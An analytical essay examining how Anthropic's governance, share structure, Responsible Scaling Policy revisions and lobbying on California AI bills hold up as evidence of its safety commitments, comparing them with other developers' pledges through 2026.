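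In 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. When Anthropic announced the trust, it had described "failsafe" provisions that let large supermajorities of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but didn't give the figures. If Amazon, Google and a few funds had been able to reach the threshold, the trust could have acted only when those investors didn't object.

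Stein-Perlman did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith, but he warned that the trust's rules could easily leave it powerless "even if the people who wrote it weren't trying to sabotage it". The trust exists to act against people with enormous sums at stake, which is difficult. Founders writing such rules would want a way to remove trustees who went wrong. Each provision for doing so could seem prudent, yet together they could leave the trustees with little power without anyone noticing.

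Two years later, loops still could not find the trust agreement, or a separate voting agreement that might limit which directors the trust could appoint. The post calls on Anthropic to publish both. The company has no obvious safety reason to keep them private, since they cover elections and majorities, not how its models work.

Anthropic has generally replied that the trust is an experiment and needs room to correct mistakes. In its filing, it defends its plans for a future without Class T stock as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". This has some merit, because nobody else could correct five trustees with a mistaken idea of the public good. A disinterested designer might well include an override, but would probably give it to a court or a public official, as the agreement over OpenAI partly does, and would certainly publish it.

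On Mowshowitz's reading of the stock market filing, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker says the structure is very hard to change because several groups have to agree. So outside investors probably can't get rid of the trust by themselves, and Stein-Perlman's worry about them is now weaker. The people who can are the founders and employees, who build the models, own shares in the company and may believe most strongly in what it is doing. In 2023, OpenAI's staff had no formal power over the board but defeated it by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat, and they would also have a vote.

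### What the stock market listing changed

Shareholders who want quick profits usually put pressure on companies that sell shares to the public, but Anthropic has prevented them from doing so through votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that holders of ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. The founders' share keeps 50.1% of the general vote however many shares Anthropic sells. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use it, it follows the votes of ordinary shareholders. It disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

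The filing justifies this by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may be, since they have thought about the dangers of AI for longer than most fund managers, and founders who can ignore investors might set stricter thresholds than investors would want. But nearly every founder who has kept control of a company has probably believed something similar. The founders now have less to fear from investors, so the trust's most important remaining task is to restrain the founders.

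Investors and suppliers can also apply pressure without votes. According to Zinner, Anthropic must pay about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, nearly all of it for computing power. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion. Four quarters at that level would bring in about $67 billion, slightly less than those payments alone. The share sale brought in about $117 billion after costs, so Anthropic could afford to delay a model for several months. But its longer-term commitments total roughly $900 billion, and it can meet them only if its sales keep growing substantially. Those commitments would put pressure on any director, whoever elected them, who had to decide whether a doubtful safety test justified a delay.

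The listing strengthened one outside check on Anthropic. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its purpose, but at a private company they must own at least 2% of the shares. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, that was about $19 billion of stock. At a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough, so a pension fund or a wealthy campaigner could now bring a case that previously only a few very large investors could have brought. However, courts give directors wide discretion in such decisions, and people who own no shares still can't sue.

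Anthropic also mostly judges for itself whether it has served its purpose. Experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway in how it measures public benefit, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). In its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, Anthropic defines five goals and assesses its own progress towards them. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The report ends with a commentary from the trust, so at least one assessment comes from people without shares in the company. Outside auditors would be better still, particularly if the trust could choose them.

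### Costly acts as evidence of motive

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test of Anthropic's mission will come when public benefit "becomes costly". Anthropic had already faced one such test, in its dispute with the Pentagon.

The US military was using Claude under a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label it a supply-chain risk. The label threatened far more than the contract, because it could stop other military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic sued, and told the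 court that it might lose billions of dollars in revenue that year. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

Anthropic seems to have lost much less than it feared. Its revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters, and the contract's full value was only about 1% of third-quarter revenue. Some of the publicity may have helped, since Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store shortly after the refusal. But the company could not have counted on any of this in February. An act's value as evidence of motive depends on the harm people expected when they chose it, and Anthropic's leaders were defying a government that could do them serious harm.

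Invented figures can illustrate how much a developer's refusal of the Pentagon's terms should change an observer's mind. Suppose the observer starts by thinking the developer equally likely to be sincere or to care only about profit and image. Suppose also that a sincere developer would refuse the terms 60% of the time and an insincere one 20% of the time, perhaps hoping to impress customers and recruits. After seeing a refusal, the observer should put the chance of sincerity at 75%. The same reasoning applies to any sacrifice, which is better evidence of sincerity the less likely insincere people are to make it.

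Suppose the observer also wonders whether the developer's threshold for releasing dangerous models is too loose, and again starts at 50%. Developers with a loose threshold and developers with a sound one would be about equally likely to refuse to help with mass surveillance, so the refusal leaves this estimate at 50%.

Everyone at Anthropic could see the conflict between money and principle in the Pentagon's demand, so honest people could notice it and choose principle. Self-serving bias mostly affects decisions where people see no conflict, such as whether to repeat an alarming safety test but not a reassuring one. Willingness to lose a contract gives little protection against that kind of bias.

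The refusal also limited what a customer could do with Claude without limiting Anthropic, which kept the power to set those limits. The Pentagon argued that an elected government, not a private supplier, should decide which lawful military uses are acceptable. Anthropic may have been right about surveillance, but it was also defending its own authority. In the same month, it dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind, which would have limited what it could build.

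The founders' personal pledges cost far more than the Pentagon contract. Each has promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth some $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November, so each would give up about $17 billion and keep about $4 billion. People who cared only about wealth would be unlikely to make and keep such a promise. But founders who plan to give away most of their shares still have an unselfish reason to want a high share price, as the directors of the OpenAI Foundation do. The founders' special share would also let them keep almost all their control after giving away their stock.

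### Whether safety-minded staff should stay

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the best-known scientists to warn about advanced AI, advised safety-minded staff to leave frontier AI companies. His advice implies he thinks their good intentions benefit the public more outside these companies than inside them.

Besides doing research, staff who stay reassure customers, legislators and new recruits that the company is run carefully, whether or not anyone follows their advice. Their views may also drift towards their employer's. If they left, they could become the advisers legislators most lack, people who understand the technology and have no reason to want a loose rule.

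The case for staying is that a company needs people who will object. Suppose that 40 of the 100 people who advise on a release think the company's threshold is too loose. If 30 of those 40 resign, the share of doubters falls from 40% to 14%, and the other side will win the next debate much more easily. Those who leave also lose access to the newest models and test results, so their knowledge goes out of date within months. At Anthropic they would also give up their Class E votes, so colleagues with fewer doubts would decide any employee vote on the trust's future.

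Which argument is stronger probably depends on the job. Employees have a good reason to stay if they can delay a release or if other companies will use their research. They don't if managers politely ignore their warnings, and by staying they may give the company a reputation for caution that it hasn't earned. Employees have to judge which position they are in while holding shares that may be worth millions of dollars, and believing they are needed inside lets them keep earning more. Bengio also has an interest, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that needs researchers of this kind. An employee could use the exercise that worked in the mock lawsuit and write down the best reasons for leaving, along with the events that would make them go. Giving the list to a friend outside the company would make it harder to forget when one of those events occurred.

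## Voluntary safety pledges and how they were kept or rewritten

Frontier developers publish safety policies that describe what their models might one day be able to do and how the companies will respond. If staff make these decisions before a particular launch depends on them, self-serving bias should have less effect.

Such a policy has four parts. The company sets a capability threshold, which is a dangerous capability such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. It chooses a test for whether a model has reached the threshold and a safeguard for any model that has, for instance filters that block dangerous questions. It also promises what it will do if the safeguard isn't ready, which might be to stop training the model or delay its release.

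The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) included among its thresholds an early ability to copy itself and survive without human help, which a model would reach by succeeding half the time on a list of tasks. Staff would test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it had grown fourfold. They designed the tests to give a warning while a model would still need about six times as much effective computing power to reach the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could therefore grow fourfold before the next test without becoming dangerous.

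Anthropic took outside advice, but it set the thresholds, ran the tests and judged the safeguards itself. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but didn't need the trust's consent.

If a test result was alarming, staff would pause training and ask whether the test had been too cautious. If they decided it had, they would write a new test, update the policy and resume training. This was sensible, because the early tests were crude. But Anthropic promised to revisit a reassuring result only if the model turned out to be more capable than the test had shown. Repeating a test only after an alarming result, as in the earlier calculation, increases the number of dangerous models that pass, even when everyone is honest.

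### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House, and nine more had joined a year later. The commitments included letting outsiders probe their models for flaws, reporting on what the models could do, and protecting the models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The White House created no penalty for breaking these promises and no system for checking whether the companies kept them.

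In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed about 76% of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements by discussion. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before that cutoff, came last with 13%.

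Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but 17% fits its scores for individual companies.) Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. High scores can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92% for labelling AI-made sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either and so had nothing to label.

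On the individual indicators, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. One would expect this pattern if companies mostly kept the promises that suited them, although authority inside a company is harder to document than a model's abilities.

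*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. The interviews suggest that these workers had little power over products and got changes made mainly by presenting an ethical problem as a legal risk or a quality defect. A company can therefore make a sincere pledge, employ sincere people to carry it out, and still release the product unchanged.

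It is also unclear how much the White House commitments changed companies' behaviour. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign scored higher because their business already fitted the promises better. If so, a high score partly reflects what a company would have done anyway.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise. Each would publish its own thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in February 2025, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic and 11 other companies had published safety frameworks by early 2026.

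The Seoul commitments left companies room to interpret them, as a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed. Google opened the model to the public in March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and it had labelled the early version experimental. The companies had promised transparency at Seoul but had not set a deadline for reporting on each model or said whether an experimental release counted. Google could therefore choose the interpretation that suited it, perhaps sincerely, and nobody had the authority to overrule it.

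### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy came first, and in it the company promised more than it had to. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British support for such policies.

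In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic anticipated the argument that rivals might be worse. It wrote that the danger from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours" to pose a danger, and that it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state rushing towards an imminent global catastrophe, and Anthropic said it would consult governments first.

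The policy seems to have changed what the company did. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing staff to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025 the company brought in its stricter safeguards without being certain that its models needed them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the original announcement.

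Anthropic also began to amend the text. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold safety margin because it thought the science was too immature to support a specific margin. It lengthened one interval between tests from three months to six and turned the threshold for self-copying into a "checkpoint" that would prompt further study. Williams and Freund point out that it also broadened the emergency exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

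In May 2025 it narrowed the stricter security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning employees skilled enough to steal a model. It argued that too few people could do this to affect the risk much.

The company gave a respectable reason for each change, and some amendments added thresholds. The change on insiders is the hardest to accept as disinterested, because Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month it was due to meet it. Its engineers may have learned only then which threats were worth defending against. But people about to miss a deadline are also more easily persuaded that some of the work is unnecessary.

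### The February 2026 rewrite

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. The company then rewrote the whole document. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

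| Version | If safeguards aren't ready | When rivals' conduct matters |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic will pause training or delay release | Only in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | Same promise | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protection |
| February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safety measures that it hasn't matched |
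| July 2026 | Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" | Same two cases |

The two remaining promises to delay are narrow. They apply only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, or "strong evidence" that every competitor close to building one can make a strong case for its safety. Neither promise applies if the evidence is mixed or if even one careless rival is close behind, and the second case is probably when the public would most want someone to stop.

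Anthropic added new duties in exchange. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". The chief executive and a member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether a risk is acceptable. If their case depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous too, the board and the trust must also approve it. Outsiders must review a report only if it covers a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and if Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge it. An outside body checks about once a year whether the company has followed its procedures.

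Anthropic gives three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had become less interested in regulating AI. Third, one company alone might be unable to put in place the safeguards for more capable models. The research organisation RAND judged that the strongest standard of security against theft was "currently not possible".

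The company says it could have kept its promise by defining the next set of safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily. Its decision not to do this counts in its favour, because a company concerned only with appearances might well have done it.

Williams and Freund describe another argument for the change, which is that Anthropic's staff had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to pause. To argue this is to concede that a burdensome promise can bias the people who judge whether it applies. Without the threat of a pause, the company's reports should be more candid, much as the expert in the formal model discloses more when less depends on the answer. But the public would then be getting those more honest warnings from a company that has not promised to act on them. Having an outsider judge whether a model had crossed a threshold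 could have removed the same pressure on staff while keeping the promise.

They were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive. They had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise that it would break. This is persuasive if they were right that Anthropic would not have paused. They also acknowledge that under the old promise, releasing an inadequately protected model would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation. They object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

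An early outside review supports that last concern. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the part of the first Risk Report on automated research, where Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low. Anthropic's own staff and executives had thought the argument good enough to publish, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". The conclusion could still be true, and a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sums up METR's position as questioning the method while affirming that the risk was low. Anthropic did not have to show METR its unpublished material.

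#### Four amendments in five months

Anthropic had amended its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times by July 2026, according to the policy's list of changes. In April it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which went beyond the February version's requirements. It also added that it might pause in situations its two promises didn't cover. In July it stopped sharing completely unredacted Risk Reports with all regular staff and promised instead to show them to at least 200 employees.

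The July version also clarified when AI has "automated" AI research. In February, Anthropic had set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of past progress into one. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its former speed without AI tools, and the tools bring it back up to that speed. The tools would then have doubled the pace of research, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because progress is no faster than before. It reasons that the threshold should mark the start of a dramatic acceleration, and in this case there might not be one.

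That definition is defensible, but the same threshold determines when outside review can become compulsory and when the two promises to delay apply, so the narrower reading makes each of these less likely. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", so a lot depends on who can keep redefining it.

Anthropic still listed the July version of its voluntary safety framework as current in December 2026. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish safety frameworks, but Anthropic meets these requirements largely through a separate document, so it can still rewrite the voluntary one.

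### Would pausing alone make things worse?

Anthropic mainly defends the rewrite by arguing that a careful developer that stops alone will hand the lead to careless ones. One of its executives told TIME, in an interview that Semafor quotes, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member said the company preferred flexibility to tying itself to the mast, an image that an admirer had once used to praise OpenAI's nonprofit.

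A hypothetical example shows when the defence works. Suppose a developer's next model has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe if released now, and a 1% chance if the developer first spends six months improving the safeguards. A rival's model has a 5% chance, and only the leading model's risk matters. Releasing now keeps the developer in the lead, so the risk is 3%. If the developer pauses, the risk is 5% if the rival overtakes it and 1% if it doesn't. Pausing is therefore safer if the rival has less than a 50% chance of taking the lead.

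Suppose the developer's staff overestimate the danger from the rival's model, putting it at 9% when it is really 3%, the same as for their own unimproved model. They would refuse to pause if the rival had more than a one in four chance of overtaking them, even though pausing would be safer unless they were certain to lose the lead. So the decision depends on the staff's own estimates of how careless the rival is and how close behind it is.

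Assuming that only the leader matters also helps the defence. If the rival will release its model anyway, its 5% risk exists whether or not the developer pauses, and pausing reduces the developer's own contribution from 3% to 1%. To justify continuing, the developer must then argue that staying ahead makes other companies safer.

Anthropic argues that developers who fall behind lose their ability to do safety research and to advance the public benefit. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei calls setting an example for rivals a "race to the top" and says such strategies are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". The spread of safety policies in 2023 is good evidence that companies copy each other. But OpenAI had the stronger model at the time, so a company can evidently influence its rivals without being ahead of them, though perhaps not from far behind.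 Companies can also copy a retreat, and Williams and Freund worry that others will cite Anthropic's rewrite to justify weakening their own promises without adding new reports.

OpenAI had already allowed for this kind of adjustment in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which said that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

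OpenAI's clause was in some ways stricter than the exception Anthropic had adopted in October 2024, because it applied only after a rival's release, whereas Anthropic's could apply when a rival was merely on track to pass a threshold. In both cases, the company that wanted to relax its safeguards would decide whether the conditions were met. Anthropic warns that if careful developers pause, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. Clauses like these carry a similar risk, because one reckless company can lower standards elsewhere if careful developers may relax their safeguards whenever a rival does.

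#### Why a biased developer would believe it

The race defence lets a company do what is profitable and regard it as a duty. Every company can use it at the same time. Three leading developers might each sincerely believe that they are the most careful and that the world would be worse off if they stopped. At least two would be wrong about being the most careful, as many of the Stanford students who rated themselves better than their classmates must have been wrong. Anthropic has commented that "you can't do safety from second place", a remark that Amodei accepts could have been handled better, according to Mowshowitz. Taken literally, it would oblige every developer that cares about safety to race for first place.

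Anthropic's defence may still be right. The collective problem is real, and Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's account of it. A disinterested expert might also have rejected an unconditional pause. The 2023 policy roughly shows what Anthropic recommended when it had much less to lose, and it had already considered careless rivals by then. It may have learned since that its first position was unrealistic. But Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful developers race ahead, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because of what it predicted its competitors would do, which left more room for bias than a decision based on experience would have.

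The promises a company leaves out could help show whether its appeal to competition is sound or self-serving. Competition explains why a company would drop promises that put it at a serious disadvantage, but not why it would leave out promises that barely affect its position. Williams and Freund suggest two that Anthropic could have made in February: to maintain a minimum level of staff or funding for its safety goals, and to get the board's approval before deploying models above a certain capability. Neither would have hurt its competitive position much. The powers it gave the trust in April were a similar step.

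Outsiders could also check whether the rivals are less careful. The study of the White House commitments is only a rough guide, since it measured what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. By that measure OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, Anthropic 24 and Google 23, so none of them has much reason to think it is the only responsible one. Companies that publish little about their safety, including some abroad, could still be much worse. A developer that relies on the defence should name the rival it is worried about and show its evidence to someone who doesn't work for it.

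Anthropic could also say beforehand what would change its mind. It promises to delay if it has a clear lead, but it doesn't say how many months would count as one. If it had named a figure in February, outsiders could later have checked whether it was applying its own rule. Without a figure, staff will have to decide what counts as a clear lead when recognising one would force them to delay.

The best test of a developer's sincerity would be an offer from its rivals to slow down together. A developer that had kept going only because of its competitors should welcome an agreement that bound them all and accept inspectors to enforce it. If it found a new reason to continue, its earlier explanation would look doubtful. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned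 over the danger of human extinction, and that heads of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown. Such calls are much weaker evidence, because they commit a developer to nothing until the others agree.

### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), the organisers say that the company's conduct does not match its branding. According to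 Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), they base the charge about pledges on the February rewrite.

Anthropic weakened its pledges, but it announced the rewrite, explained its reasons, and published a list of changes, so it is unfair to say it did this quietly. Critics have a better case when they argue that many people had thought the old promise was firmer than it was. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding, despite its exceptions, and failed to correct that impression. Customers, recruits and legislators may have trusted the company partly because of it.

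Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. The signatories include the Nobel Prize-winning economist Oliver Hart, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, as well as safety researchers and people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Agreement among people with such different views is stronger evidence than the same number of signatures from one camp, although they may have signed for incompatible reasons. Some also have commercial interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Commercial interests on either side don't make the charges or Anthropic's defence false.

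The signatories also don't say in the statement what a safe company would have done. Anthropic could be more careful than most of its competitors and still be unsafe, if the whole industry takes risks that a disinterested designer would reject. Anthropic distinguishes between the danger its models add to that already posed by its rivals' models and the danger they pose in absolute terms. It tends to defend itself by the added danger, while its critics judge it by the absolute danger.

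Amodei had answered similar charges in October, when Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published a list of criticisms that included the February rewrite. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the exchange, Amodei admitted some mistakes but defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He pointed to decisions that had cost the company money, including strict biological filters, a delay to its Mythos model and its dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz accepts that these were costly, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations had compelled the company to act.

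The sacrifices Amodei lists are a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks Anthropic's concern for safety is just marketing. They are a weaker answer to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. In a statement Constantin quotes, he warned about a company coming to believe that it serves everyone by dominating the field. A company could make all of those sacrifices and still have convinced itself of this.

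## What developers asked lawmakers to change in California, New York and the European Union

Frontier developers, including those that say they want regulation, take a close interest in what legislators write because a company can't rewrite a law whenever it likes, the way it can its own safety policy. Their lobbying provides good evidence, because outsiders can compare a bill with the changes a company asked for and with the text that passed.

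### Anthropic's requests on SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Californian state senator, proposed a law to prevent catastrophic accidents with frontier models. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), as passed by both houses in August, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the models down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on vital infrastructure that caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

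The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the computing threshold. Only one seat was reserved for the AI industry, and no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. This was a safeguard against developers deciding for themselves which models the law should cover.

A month before the vote, a stricter version of the bill would have created an agency, the Frontier Model Division, to write safety guidance, and would have let the state sue developers for large penalties before anyone was hurt. In a letter of 23 July to the chair of an Assembly committee, Anthropic (2024) declined to support this version. It argued that AI safety was too new for officials to know what worked. Its own policy was less than a year old, and staff had found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

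Anthropic proposed that each developer write and publish its own plan. The state could punish companies that had no plan, ignored their plan or lied about it. It could also act against an imminent catastrophic risk, but would otherwise wait until a catastrophe happened. A court would then consider the quality of the company's plan when deciding whether the company was liable. Anthropic called this deterrence and thought it would make good use of what developers know.

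Deterrence of this kind weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected loss to the public is $5 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $200 million, 1% of its value. If the company could remove the danger by spending $1 billion, the public would want it to, but its shareholders might not. An honest company might spend the money anyway, but a law that counted on this would depend on the company's good motives.

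The letter contains 15 requests, some large and some small. By a rough count, 12 would have eased the law's requirements for developers or their suppliers. Anthropic wanted 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident, narrower protection for whistleblowers and no duty on cloud companies to check their customers' identities. It asked that officials be able to raise the computing threshold, which would reduce the number of models covered, but not that they be able to lower it. The main request that would have made the law stricter was for developers to share liability for a catastrophe even when someone else had misused the model.

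An honest preference for light regulation would produce the same pattern, so the individual requests are more informative. A disinterested expert might well have agreed to remove a clause on uniform prices for computing power, since it had little to do with safety. It is harder to see why such an expert would give a company five times as long to report that someone had stolen a dangerous model. Anthropic argued that a short deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident, but a brief first report could have met that concern.

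Legislators accepted some of the requests. They dropped the Frontier Model Division and the pricing clause, told courts to consider the quality of a developer's plan, and replaced criminal penalties for lying to the state with civil ones, as Fortune (2024) reported. They kept the 72-hour deadline, the checks on cloud customers and the broad protection for whistleblowers.

On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) said the new text was about halfway between the original bill and its own proposal, and that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Amodei also wrote that if the law only required companies to publish their plans, they could declare "very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He therefore listed stronger incentives,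 such as liability, among three things that any law on frontier AI needed.

### The other developers and the veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator also campaigned against it.

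OpenAI's letter to Wiener (2024) began with the company's founding purpose of benefiting all of humanity and its support for federal regulation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that the bill could slow innovation and drive companies out of California. He preferred federal policy to "a patchwork of state laws" (quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*). Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

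A developer can sincerely prefer one national rule to fifty state rules, but in August 2024 no national rule was on its way. Anthropic said the same day that federal action might be best in theory, but that it didn't expect Congress to act in time. Asking for a federal law instead of a state one therefore meant, in practice, asking for no law for the time being. This position is also easier for a company to hold, because it lets staff favour regulation without accepting any particular rule.

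The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whatever people used them for. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

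His objection had some force, but it doesn't fully explain his decision. A year later he signed a law that also covered only the largest models and exempted even more companies.

### How SB 53 compares

That law was SB 53, which Wiener wrote after the veto. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect certain employees who raise concerns. The strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Comparing SB 53 with Anthropic's requests of July 2024 shows how far the law had moved.

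| | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | SB 53 as enacted, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the safety plan | Up to the company | Must reflect reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Largely up to the company |
| Reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New state regulator | None | Board of Frontier Models | None |
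| Yearly outside audit | Not mentioned | From 2026 | None |
| Checks on cloud customers | None | Required | None |
| Whistleblowers | Direct employees only | Employees and contractors | Mainly employees who work on the gravest risks |
| Plan's quality counts in court after a catastrophe | Yes | Yes | No such clause |

SB 53 is close to what Anthropic had wanted in nearly every row except the last. In 2024 the company had proposed to legislators that developers be free to write their own plans but face liability if a bad plan contributed to a disaster. California gave developers most of that freedom but left out the liability. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation that caused harm would have been at least $10 million.

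SB 53 therefore lacked something essential by the standard Amodei set in 2024. Anthropic still endorsed it. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and welcomed the exemption for smaller companies. The law is useful because a company that breaks a published promise can now be fined. But Anthropic has to change very little, because its staff were already doing most of what the law requires.

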